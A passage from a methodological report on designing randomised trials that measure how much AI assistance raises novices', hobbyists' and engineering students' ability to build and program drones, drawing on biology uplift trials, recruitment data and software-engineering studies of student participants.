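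Persistence matters because trials have a time limit. If people with AI finish a drone in six weeks and people without it take ten, an eight-week trial will show the first group succeeding and the second failing. But an attacker prepared to work for seven months, as Al-Bared may have done, would succeed either way and save only four weeks by using AI, so the trial would overstate how much AI raises that attacker's chance of success. A short trial can also understate uplift if AI helps most with problems that arise after the trial ends.

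Many attackers are probably not so patient. Righetti estimates that about a third of people who work on a biological weapon for one month would last three months, and 8% would last a full year. For people who give up that quickly, saving a few weeks could determine whether they finish.

Secrecy limits whom an attacker can ask for help. A volunteer could ask a flying club why a motor is overheating, but someone planning an attack might not dare to. AI could replace some of that help, so a trial that lets the control arm consult experienced builders may understate uplift for a secretive attacker. An attacker also has to hide from the AI company. Researchers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for a trial, as Hong and colleagues did. An attacker might instead face refusals, lose the account or settle for a weaker model that runs privately, in which case the trial would overstate uplift.

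A trial also largely leaves out the risks of arrest and injury. Suppose AI raises volunteers' success rate from 20% to 40%, but outside the laboratory the police or an accident would stop half of those who would otherwise succeed. The real success rates would be 10% and 20%, so the uplift would be 10 points instead of 20. Leaving out these risks usually makes measured uplift too large, but it could make it too small if AI also helped people avoid being stopped, which a building trial would not measure.

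These biases don't predictably cancel out, and nobody has measured them for drone building, but researchers can at least avoid adding to them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that a trial about a lone, unsophisticated actor should not depend on expensive software or powerful computers. A drone trial about lone builders should likewise give participants a modest budget and the tools of a home workshop rather than a robotics laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that an AI company's own staff may have more technical skill than many threat actors, so companies should also be wary of recruiting them.

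### When to recruit teams

Teams represent a small cell better than individuals do when the task needs more than one kind of skill. The alleged cells in the White House and Red Fort cases each relied on one or two technical members, so a trial about such cells could use teams of three or four people, one of them technical.

Recruiting teams instead of individuals can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone needs both working hardware and working software. A hobbyist working alone has a 90% chance of getting the hardware right and a 10% chance of getting the software right. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. AI raises the software chance to 50% and the overall chance to 45%, an uplift of 36 points. If the hobbyist teams up with a programmer who has an 80% chance of getting the software right without AI and 90%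 with it, AI raises the team's chance of success from 72% to 81%, an uplift of only 9 points.

The hobbyist's result shows how far AI can replace a missing programmer, and the team's result shows how much AI helps a group that already has one. A government worried about cells that lack a technical member would learn the most from a trial that includes teams with and without a programmer and tests each kind with and without AI.

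A trial of teams needs many more people than a trial of individuals, because researchers have to assign a whole team to one arm and its members share one outcome. Strangers also need time to learn to work together, which could lower success in both arms. Recruiting groups of friends or members of the same club would avoid that, but people who know each other may help each other across arms. If participants in the AI arm pass on what they have learned, the measured uplift will be too small. Recruiting each team from a different club or university would reduce this risk.

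Participants working alone are the best stand-ins for a lone builder and for many members of a large organisation. A team of four volunteers could not reproduce the Islamic State's division of labour in a few weeks, but a trial could give each participant one specialist's job, such as writing the autonomy software for a drone that someone else has built, and measure how much AI helps.

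## How should novices be recruited, and what have trials with novices found?

The upper limits proposed earlier for drone building define a novice as someone who has never done certain things, such as building a drone from parts or writing software that controls a moving robot. Applicants can say fairly reliably whether they have done these things, whereas "beginner" and "some experience" mean different things to different people.

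### Novices who can program

A study that screens participants only for robotics experience can admit people with a lot of relevant skill. For its robot-dog experiment, Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none of whom had much experience with robots. It randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without, and asked both teams to program a robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

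The participants were novices only in robotics. They worked for an AI company and used Claude every day, and Anthropic expects that people less familiar with AI would have shown a smaller difference. Although they could program, the work was not easy. The team without Claude had not connected to its robot by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

A programming background may now matter most in the control arm, where participants work without AI. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026 with a newer model working alone, the researcher only had to plug in a laptop, type the first prompt and approve the model's steps. The model still failed to fetch the ball, but it did the earlier tasks without a programmer's help. Suppose an AI agent gives anyone an 80% chance of completing a software task, while without AI a programmer has a 40% chance and a non-programmer 5%. The uplift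 would be 40 percentage points for programmers and 75 for non-programmers. A trial that admitted both as "novices" would produce a figure between the two, depending on what share of its participants were programmers.

A drone trial should therefore limit general programming experience too, for example to one or two courses and no paid programming work.

Job titles and degree subjects are a poor substitute for such limits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ten participants described as coming from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) included a computer science student and someone who had studied computer networking. Their computing background would matter in a study involving drone software, although it hardly matters for questions about viruses.

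### Who signs up

The largest laboratory trial with novices is the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three laboratory techniques. The limit did not apply to knowledge, so biology students could join if they had done little laboratory work.

The researchers advertised around Boston at universities and community events, on social media and on recruitment platforms. They paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Applicants had to be adults who knew enough English to follow written instructions and were free for the whole trial. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions on weekday mornings or afternoons.

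Of the 153 people who enrolled, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other STEM subjects and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. Most took a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end and averaged about 115, against a population norm of 100. The timetable probably explains much of this, because few people with a full-time job can spend every weekday morning in a laboratory.

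Researchers who want a wider mix of participants for a drone trial could hold sessions in the evenings and at weekends, and advertise through technical colleges and employers as well as universities. A poster offering paid participation in a study of how people learn technical skills would attract fewer people who already fly drones than a poster with a drone on it. Researchers would still need to tell applicants exactly what the study involves before they agree to join.

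Such trials are expensive. If 153 people attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend almost 24,000 hours in total. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* paid its non-programmers $28 an hour. At that rate, participants' wages alone would be about $670,000.

Shorter studies can recruit more people, but they lose many of them. For Amazon's study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people through professors and other contacts, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 became usable participants.

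| Stage | People | Whom the stage probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Over 7,000 | People connected with universities, or whom targeted social media posts reach |
| Registration | Over 2,000, or about 29% of those invited | People with free time and an interest in the subject |
| Usable participation | 527, or about 26% of those registered | People who met the training limits, turned up and produced a complete plan |

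Each stage makes the sample less like the general public, and the stages may reinforce one another. A student who reads a professor's email, fills in a survey, has taken the right course and completes a six-hour planning exercise is likely to be more organised than most people. Such a student might still resemble a threat actor, since an attacker also needs some persistence, but this is unclear.

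Gupta and colleagues lost roughly 1,500 registrants but do not say how many were ineligible, how many never came and how many produced unusable work. This matters because losing people before random assignment only narrows the population to which the result applies, while losing them afterwards, for instance because their plans were incomplete, can also make the arms differ. Researchers running a drone trial should publish how many people they lost at each step, and why.

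About 7.5% of the people Amazon invited became usable participants. At that rate, a drone trial that needed 150 novices would have to invite about 2,000 people. The real number could be much higher, because Amazon asked people for one or two days and a building trial might need them for weeks.

### What novices achieved in the laboratory

When the Active Site trial began, AI systems already did very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such knowledge to do laboratory work.

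Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

Only 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference of one person. The researchers had planned for far more people to finish. How far and how quickly participants progressed is therefore more informative than how many finished.

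The clearest sign of faster progress was in cell culture, keeping living cells healthy and growing. Participants in the AI arm took about 33 days on average, compared with about 39 in the control arm, counting those who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial. Among those who succeeded, people in the AI arm typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control arm.

The researchers then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the comparison arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up several times. Using a statistical model that allowed for this order, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped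 people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added an analysis that combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data do not rule out a small harm.

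People in the AI arm submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without AI, but they were no quicker to request the correct materials. AI could similarly speed up the start of a drone build without improving the result if a chatbot quickly produced a shopping list of parts that did not fit together.

Between weeks two and eight of the trial, participants in the AI arm came to think that AI had helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some manual skills better than text.

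Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI arm never uploaded a picture, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask why cells look unhealthy. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, so it is unclear how much using the models better would have helped.

### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect, with LLMs more than tripling novices' accuracy. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, to work with or without LLMs on longer coding and design tasks, usually one each.

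On a set of virology questions, novices scored 0.28 out of 1 with LLMs and 0.05 without. On a coding task about DNA fragments, they scored 0.78 with LLMs and 0.17 without. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. However, the experts had no LLMs and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of these sets.

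This study and the laboratory trial could both be right for several reasons. The most important is probably that an LLM can produce the whole answer to a written question. On many of the question sets, LLMs alone did better than novices using LLMs, so a participant could often have done better by just copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, a participant who received perfect advice still had to carry it out and notice when something went wrong.

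The participants' backgrounds also suited the computer tasks. The 47 people who did the coding already knew how to program, and AI supplied the biology they lacked. The laboratory novices had little bench experience, and AI could not provide it.

Chance may also explain part of the contrast, because the main laboratory result depends on only nine successes, whereas the computer study collected answers to many separate questions.

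Chan and colleagues conclude from the two results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. But in the laboratory trial, the AI arm's success rate on molecular cloning was 2.8 percentage points lower than the control arm's, even though cloning involved more computer work than cell culture did, including the analysis of DNA sequences. That difference could easily be chance, but the models' frequent errors in the sequences may have contributed. AI seems to help with digital work only when the model is good at the particular task.

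### What carries over to drones

A drone trial would involve both kinds of work. Writing autonomy software resembles the coding tasks, because an AI system can produce the finished code, and current models are far better at this than those of mid-2025. Assembly resembles the laboratory work, because the AI can give advice but the novice has to solder and connect the parts. A reasonable guess is that novices would show large uplift on the software and a smaller, less certain uplift on the hardware. The trial should score the two separately, since a single pass-or-fail score for the finished drone would hide a large software gain whenever the hardware failed.

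AI could be more useful for hardware than it was in the laboratory because hardware mistakes show sooner. A mistake in cell culture may take days to show, but a motor that turns the wrong way is obvious within seconds. A novice can describe the fault to a chatbot, try its suggestion and report back many times in an afternoon. Quick feedback also helps the control arm, so it could raise or lower uplift.

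The effect sizes from biology should not carry over to drone building at all. The laboratory trial used models now more than a year old, and no one knows how the difficulty of its tasks compares with that of building a drone. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but cloning and virus production were still much harder for novices than they expected, and cell culture was easier.

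The laboratory trials' methods are more useful for designing a drone trial than their numerical results. A drone trial could copy their step-by-step scoring, recording whether and when each participant completes steps such as choosing compatible parts, powering up the drone, making it hover and making it follow a simple route. Participants' AI training before the trial should include practice in sending a model photographs of wiring, because many of the laboratory novices never used pictures.

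### Do kits and videos make assembly too easy?

In Ukraine, volunteer programmes have taught civilians to assemble FPV drones at home from a standard list of parts, using written instructions and video lessons. This suggests that many people with no technical background can assemble a drone without AI. But these volunteers build a design that someone else has already tested, and they can usually ask an experienced builder for help.

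Production figures from such programmes are also a poor guide to how often a trial's control group would succeed. Suppose 100 people start building a drone, 60 finish and send it in, and inspectors accept 54. The inspectors rejected only 10% of the drones, which makes assembly look easy, but only 54% of the people who started succeeded. Researchers planning a trial would need to know how many people started, how many hours they spent and how much help they received.

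Assembly can also be very hard for novices, as it was for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reporter, but the difficulty depends heavily on what they start with. Someone who buys a complete kit with matching instructions does not have to choose parts, check that they are compatible or work out how to connect them.

Giving participants so much information could remove most of the benefit of AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* contains a possible example. On one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so the usual advantage of AI disappeared. The researchers suspect that the paper was the reason, because participants no longer had to find the key information themselves. Only about 15 people did the task, so this explanation still needs testing.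 In the robot-dog experiment, Anthropic likewise expected no uplift in the first phase, when both teams drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller.

Videos alone probably would not make assembly too easy for a trial to detect a benefit from AI. In the laboratory trial, both arms had YouTube and more than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, but the AI arm still did somewhat better and finished sooner. A drone trial should allow videos in both arms, because a real builder would have them and removing them would make AI look more useful than it is.

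The best task for novices is therefore likely to provide more than an empty workbench but less than a complete kit. Researchers could give each participant a budget and a catalogue of hobby parts, some of which do not work together, and no instructions. This would mirror the laboratory trial, whose inventory included irrelevant materials, and participants would still have to choose the parts themselves, which they would not have to do with a kit.

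A small pilot without AI could then show whether the difficulty is about right. If 7 of 20 novices succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 18% and 57%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a severe floor effect and a ceiling effect. If 19 of 20 succeeded, the researchers would know to make the task harder, or to measure speed and quality instead of completion.

### Vetting and consent

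A building trial teaches people a skill that a few of them could later misuse. Hong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem mainly through task design. Participants grew harmless cells and worked with a virus that does not cause disease, and the tasks, even taken together, did not amount to making anything dangerous. The published entry criteria covered experience, availability, English and willingness to follow the rules, but not a background check.

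Amazon's vetting also focused mainly on skill. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about their citizenship, age, military and other affiliations, courses and experience with LLMs. They then checked each person by hand. They say this was to confirm eligibility and assign people to the right subject.

Screening for bad intent is much harder, because so few people have it. If one adult in a million wanted to carry out an attack, and a drone study attracted such people at 100 times the normal rate, a trial of 150 people would have about a 1.5% chance of including one. At that rate, a screening test that caught 90% of would-be attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would reject more than 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. Strict checks would also make the volunteers even more law-abiding than the people they stand in for.

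Researchers should still confirm each applicant's identity, which is easy and may discourage someone with bad intentions from applying. They should also decide in advance what they will do if a participant makes a threat or asks a model for help with a weapon, and who will read the chat logs closely enough to notice.

Task design can reduce the risk from every participant, including those whom screening would miss. In a drone trial, participants could program small drones without payloads to follow a coloured marker inside a netted hall. The researchers would keep the drones, code and laptops at the end. If the study used a model without its usual safeguards, participants should have access to it only on study laptops during sessions, as in the laboratory trial.

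Having each participant assemble one drone and write software for another would reduce the risk further, because no participant would build a complete autonomous system. But the trial would then no longer test whether novices can combine the parts, which may be one of the hardest stages. Hong and colleagues accept the same limitation, since their participants completed separate procedures and never joined them into a single project. For hobby-grade drones with harmless tasks, an ethics committee might reasonably allow participants to build the complete system.

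Participants also need to know what they are agreeing to. An ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and everyone gave written consent after learning that they could leave and still be paid for the time they had worked. A drone trial should do the same and explain the physical risks, such as spinning propellers and batteries that can catch fire. It should also tell participants that the researchers will record their searches and AI conversations, as Hong and colleagues did.

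The consent form should also state that the study is partly about misuse. Some people will decline, which could bias the sample slightly, but many participants would want to know. A trial that measures whether people can build a drone that flies doesn't need to have them play an attacker. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a page about an invented attacker's life and motives because the task was to plan an attack.

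## What would hobbyist FPV builders and engineering students show that novices cannot?

A novice who can't get the motors turning never reaches the software, so a trial can't measure how much AI would have helped with it. Hobbyist FPV builders and engineering students already know part of the work, so a trial with them can test whether AI supplies the part they lack. Most hobbyists probably lack knowledge of autonomy software. Many students can program and have studied control theory, the mathematics of keeping a moving system stable, but have never built or flown a drone.

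In the earlier example of a hobbyist working alone, AI help with the software raised the chance of finishing the drone from 9% to 45%. If a novice's chance of getting the software right also rose from 10% to 50%, but their chance of working hardware was only 20%, their chance of finishing would rise from 2% to 10%. In a trial that counted finished drones, the uplift would be 36 percentage points for hobbyists and 8 for novices, even though AI raised the chance of getting the software right by the same amount for both.

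### Tasks that leave room for uplift

The entries below are expectations, and a pilot without AI would have to check them.

| Task | Hobbyist FPV builders | Students who program but have never built a drone | Students with drone or model-aircraft projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose parts, assemble a drone and make it hover | Ceiling effect likely, so only speed could improve | Good chance of seeing uplift | Little room for those who did the building |
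| Find faults that researchers have planted in a ready-built drone | Little room unless the faults are unusual | Good chance of seeing uplift | Depends on their role in the project |
| Write software that makes a ready-built drone follow a coloured marker | Good chance of seeing uplift, with some risk of a floor effect in the control arm | Some room, less for those who have taken robotics courses | Depends on their role in the project |
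| Build and program the whole drone | Tests whether AI can replace a programmer | Tests whether AI can replace a practised builder | Tests whether AI can fill smaller gaps |

Free autopilot programs can already fly a drone along a set route, so a hobbyist who knows about them could complete a simple navigation task without using AI or writing any code. The control arm should be allowed to use these programs, so the software task should require something they don't do on their own.

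Hobbyists could also show whether hardware knowledge makes AI more useful for software. If AI helped hobbyists more than novices on the same software task, and nobody in either group could program, the hobbyists' experience with real aircraft would be a likely reason. For example, when a drone drifts sideways, a hobbyist may know to check for a damaged propeller before asking the AI to rewrite the code, while a novice might have the AI rewrite code that already works.

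### What FPV builders know

The best evidence on hobbyists is *Let's Fly! An Analysis of Flying FPV Drones Through an Online Survey* (Tezza, Laesker and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 515 FPV pilots. Of these pilots, 93.4% had built a drone. The survey included 147 people who had no background in electronics before they took up the hobby. All of them had since built at least one drone, and 90 had built five or more.

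These figures show that people without technical training can learn to build drones. Like the Ukrainian production figures, they leave out everyone who gave up, so they don't show what share of people who try succeed.

People often teach themselves to build drones. Flight Safety Australia's *Drone Flyer Diaries* profiles the president of a racing club who saw some footage, did some research and worked out how to build one. FPV racing drones are typically home-built from manufactured components, so people who want to race have a reason to learn. Drones also crash, and several pilots in the survey advised beginners to build their own so that they would know how to repair it.

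The evidence that hobbyists lack autonomy software skills is indirect. About 92% of the pilots mainly flew in acrobatic mode, in which the drone doesn't level itself, and fewer than 1% preferred a mode that holds the drone's position. Most evidently enjoy controlling the aircraft themselves, but a software engineer may enjoy that too. Tezza and colleagues also note that building a drone can involve compiling software and loading it onto a chip. Researchers should therefore ask each hobbyist about their programming skills.

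The size of the hobby is also uncertain, which makes it hard to estimate how much hobbyists add to the overall danger. No recent count of FPV builders seems to exist. Tezza and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast of 3.8 million registered drones in the United States by 2022, but this figure includes drones of every kind and is a number of aircraft rather than people.

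### How much piloting skill matters

Most research on skilled drone users concerns flying. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, studied 21 men who had flown FPV drones for at least a year and competed in at least two official races. The researchers recruited them through a local racing association's website and paid them 25 Swiss francs an hour. After 25 minutes of practice in a simulator, each pilot flew five runs on each of two tracks while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The pilots looked at each gate about 1.5 seconds before reaching it, and the drone changed direction about a fifth of a second after their gaze did.

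These experienced pilots improved quickly, which is the more useful result for an uplift study. Between the first run and the fifth, their average number of laps in two minutes rose from 6.5 to 7.8, and their average fastest lap fell from 13.8 seconds to 11.9. Even skilled pilots need time to get used to an unfamiliar drone, so a trial that scores flying should let everyone practise first. About a third of the valid laps included a collision. A collision does little harm in a simulator, but in a building trial it could destroy a well-built drone and make its builder look unsuccessful.

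Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza had no beginners to compare with their experts, but other small studies included them. *Expertise Affects Drone Racing Performance* (2021) found that five professionals consistently beat five beginners on a real track. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022) counted anyone with at least 15 hours of flying as an expert. They did better than novices on every task except flying from side to side, and only the novices got worse when they had to fly a slalom.

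*Neurocognitive factors of new drone Pilots* seems to conflict with this. Thirty-one people who had never flown and five experienced pilots took memory and attention tests, then flew a real drone. The newcomers with the best scores for working memory, spatial processing and concentration flew about as well as the experienced pilots. With only five experienced pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two findings may also be compatible, because racing through gates demands much more than a few set manoeuvres.

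None of these studies examined building or AI. They suggest that a drone trial should ask for simple flying only, or have a staff pilot do the test flights, so that years of piloting practice don't decide who succeeds. A trial of autonomy software can avoid this problem. In 2021, Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza wrote that humans raced drones faster than algorithms did. An autonomous drone has since beaten three former human world champions, according to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026). The race took place in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and the drone could fly at almost 100 km/h, according to *À 100 km/h, un drone FPV autonome bat des champions humains* (Adrien, 2026). Piloting skill therefore no longer limits what a drone can do if someone can write the software, but racing software this good is far beyond what a trial should expect from hobbyists.

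### Bias from forums and races

Tezza and colleagues recruited only online, through FPV drone groups and channels on Facebook, Twitch, Discord, Twitter and Reddit. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a US association, had earlier used a similar approach for a survey described in Model Aviation (2014), collecting 3,665 responses through its website, a blog, a network of drone user groups and many online forums.

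Forums are probably the cheapest way to find builders, but they favour people who are keen on the hobby and like discussing it. They would miss people who build alone and never post, who may be closer to a lone threat actor than the regulars are. The sample was also 98% male, and only 41% were under 35, whereas Al-Bared and the defendants in the alleged White House plot were all under 35.

Recruiting at races would narrow the sample further. In the survey, 43% of pilots flew only freestyle, meaning tricks and exploration, and would not be at a race. Among the racing pilots, 80% competed at some level and 15% had some sponsorship. Racers may be unusually good at tuning and repairing a drone quickly, which would make a ceiling effect on hardware tasks even more likely.

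A regulator could reach a wider group. The FAA sends out a link to its *Survey of Unmanned-Aircraft-Systems Operators* and asks recipients to respond even if they have stopped flying. Former hobbyists are useful participants because some of them found the hobby too difficult. A regulator would still miss builders it doesn't know about, and it may be unwilling to contact the people on its list for a study of misuse. A research team without a regulator's help could recruit through places such as clubs, parts shops, repair workshops and forums, and report how many participants came from each.

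### When hobbyists help one another

Hobbyists often ask one another for help, and two members of the same club may end up in different arms of the study. If the member with AI access shares AI-written code with the other, the measured uplift would be too small.

Suppose AI raises success on the software task from 20% to 60%. If a quarter of the control arm gets the AI arm's code and then does equally well, the control success rate becomes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%. The measured uplift is then 30 percentage points instead of 40. AI help can also reach the control arm through a public forum, where a stranger may paste in a chatbot's reply without saying so.

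Both arms should still be able to read forums but not post, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Researchers could also keep code on study laptops and recruit only a few people from each club. Alternatively, they could assign each club to a single arm, which prevents most sharing but requires many more participants. At the end, researchers should ask everyone what help they received, since some leakage will happen anyway.

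### Year, discipline and project experience

Engineering students vary widely in skill. A first-year student may know little more than a novice, while a doctoral student in robotics may be close to a professional. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) reports that the software researcher Runeson (2003) found clear differences between first-year and graduate students. Student teams at MIT have been building jet engines with AI assistants, and the university's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that the two more senior teams had completed full engine tests by the end of May. Seniority may have helped, but there were too few teams to establish that.

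A student's discipline affects which skill gap AI has to fill. Computer science students may never have soldered anything, whereas mechanical engineers may be good with tools but write little code. *Keeping the AI Train on the Tracks* (Cramer, Grandi and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI coding tools let a group of mechanical engineers at the design software company Autodesk pursue ideas that gaps in their skills had held up. This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group, but it suggests that mechanical engineering students could show large uplift on software. Mechatronics students, who combine mechanics, electronics and programming, might show less, particularly if they have already worked with drones. What engineering students learn about drones also depends on their level of study, according to *Multirotor UAV*, which presents drones as a teaching platform for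 an undergraduate programme in Croatia.

Projects outside the classroom may matter more than a student's year or discipline. In April 2026, 89 teams with 1,179 students took part in Design/Build/Fly, a yearly contest for radio-controlled aircraft, according to Aerospace America. Team membership is little evidence of what one person can do. One captain said the team had divided the challenge among its members, so an applicant might have written optimisation software and never touched the aircraft. Researchers should ask what each applicant personally built or programmed, then check the answers with a skill test.

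These students also already use AI. Aerospace America surveyed ten leading teams, and only two believed that none of their members had used it for research or design. Most of the use was for early research, not final designs. They would need less AI training than novices, but keeping the control arm from using AI would be harder, and some might refuse to join a trial that could leave them without it.

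Some students know too much for the software task. Stanford held its first automated drone hackathon in November 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *The first ever Stanford automated drone hackathon*). Thousands of teams entered another competition, in which every team programs an identical drone to race with one camera, no satellite positioning and no pilot (Brejlová, *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*). Many entrants would exceed the upper limit proposed earlier for the software task, but they could form a separate cohort for harder tasks. Researchers who recruit at such events should say clearly who is paying for the study, because some sponsors of the Stanford event were defence companies and students had reason to ask whether it was a recruiting exercise.

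### Course credit, classmates and term dates

Universities make recruitment easy because a lecturer can reach a hundred suitable people in one email. But students may feel unable to refuse someone who marks their work. Someone outside the course should run the recruitment, and lecturers should not know who took part until they have submitted the marks.

Course credit attracts students who would not join for money, including some who mainly need the marks. The credit should depend on attendance rather than success, since marks for a better drone would tempt students in the control arm to use AI secretly. Students who decline should be able to earn the same credit through other work of similar length.

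Classmates create the same leakage problem as clubs, and they have also had the same lecturers and exercises. A trial with sixty students from one course might therefore mostly show what AI adds to that course. Recruiting six students from each of ten universities would give a more general result, but each site would need equipment and supervision.

Timing affects who joins and what they learn during the trial. An eight-week trial during term competes with coursework and exams, and members of aircraft teams are especially busy before a contest. A summer trial avoids these problems but misses students who go home or have paid work elsewhere. During term, participants may also learn how to do the task in a robotics course. Random assignment spreads this learning across both arms, but the learning could still raise the control group's success rate and leave less room for AI to improve on it.

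### Can students stand in for professionals?

Software researchers have argued for decades about using students as participants, largely because so many of their experiments depend on them. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) cites a finding that 87% of experiments published between 1993 and 2002 used students. This reliance has continued. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) counted 1,752 participants in experiments from three leading journals in 2015–2017, of whom only 139 (8%) were professionals.

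Some of the evidence supports using students. As Romano and colleagues summarise it, Salman and colleagues (2015) compared graduate students and professionals who were learning test-driven development, a method in which programmers write tests before the code. The quality of the two groups' code differed only slightly, and Salman and colleagues concluded that students and professionals perform similarly when a technology is new to both. That condition would only partly hold in a drone trial, because robotics engineers already know how to program robots, even if the AI system is new to everyone.

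Falessi and colleagues (2018) relied on expert opinion instead of measuring performance. They gathered the views of 65 researchers, drew up 14 statements and asked 27 experts how far they agreed. They concluded that using students is a justifiable simplification, provided researchers understand which developers the students represent. *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments* (2021) adds that Falessi and colleagues thought it inappropriate to divide participants simply into students and professionals. They also suggested that experiments with professionals underestimate the benefits of a new technology. If that is true of AI, replacing engineers with students would make uplift look larger than it is for engineers.

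In the newest comparison, Romano and colleagues compared 62 undergraduates with 42 professionals who fixed bugs in the same Java program without AI. The students fixed 55% of their bugs on average and the professionals 28%. But the students had 40 minutes to fix four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes to fix six and were interrupted three times by simulated messages from a manager or customer. The students fixed about 2.2 bugs each and the professionals about 1.7, a much smaller gap than the one between the percentages.

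The students had other advantages too. They had been trained in bug fixing, were in their fifth experimental session and earned two bonus points on their course mark, whereas the professionals received no reward. The professionals at one of the three company sites, who averaged only about two and a half years of experience, did not differ significantly from the students. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that working conditions matter than that students are better programmers.

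Most of this literature compares how well people perform, while an uplift study measures how much AI improves their performance. Suppose that students and professionals both succeed 50% of the time without AI, but AI raises the students to 80% and the professionals to 60%. A comparison without AI would suggest that students could stand in perfectly for professionals, yet their uplift would be three times as large. *The Price of Using Students* urges researchers to address the possibility that skill changes how much people benefit from a treatment.

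Whether students are suitable participants also depends on whom they are meant to represent. In *Inferencing into the void*, a response to Falessi and colleagues, Shepperd (2018) warns about implicit populations, groups to which researchers apply their results without defining them. Software researchers usually want to learn about professional developers, whereas misuse researchers want to learn about threat actors, some of whom, like Al-Bared, have been students. Students are therefore a reasonable proxy for people with some technical education, even if they are poor substitutes for robotics engineers.

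### An early experiment on drone design

*When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment, run years before the current AI systems, in which 71 engineering students from 18 US universities designed drones, 38 with AI and 33 without. The students worked only on screen, using HyForm, an online platform for design research. They had two 20-minute sessions and received a $20 gift card.

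Participants started from a basic drone and changed its batteries, motors, rotors and wing sections. The platform then calculated the design's range, speed, cost and carrying capacity. The AI was a recommender rather than a chatbot, and suggested designs similar to the participant's current one from a database that a neural network helped generate. Participants worked through five levels of increasingly demanding goals.

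The AI arm submitted more distinct designs and more designs that met the second and third levels. The first level left little room for improvement, since participants without AI already met about 3.5 of its four goals on average, compared with 3.8 in the AI arm. Only one person in each arm met the goals at each of the first four levels, and nobody submitted a design that met the fifth.

Song and colleagues conclude that AI helped most with moderately complex goals and less with highly complex ones, but it may have improved the hardest designs just as much. The AI arm's designs were better by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) at the third level and by 0.68 at the fourth. Only the first difference was statistically significant, probably because fewer designs reached the fourth level.

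The published accounts do not make clear how many people took part or how much drone-building experience they had. *Data on the design and operation of drones* (Zhang, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021), a separate description of the data, lists 73 people, 36 with AI and 37 without. Dropouts alone cannot explain the difference, because the smaller total has more people in the AI arm than the larger one. Of the 67 participants whose survey answers Song and colleagues used, 55 rated themselves beginners or intermediate in engineering design. Sixty-two said they were not professional drone builders, but a hobbyist who had built ten drones would give the same answer as someone who had never seen a drone's parts.

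HyForm's recruitment avoided some of the problems of recruiting classmates, since participants came from many universities and took part remotely and anonymously. Zhang and colleagues also ran a team version, in which they assigned 264 students to 44 teams of six and gave half the teams AI, so the study yielded only 44 team results.

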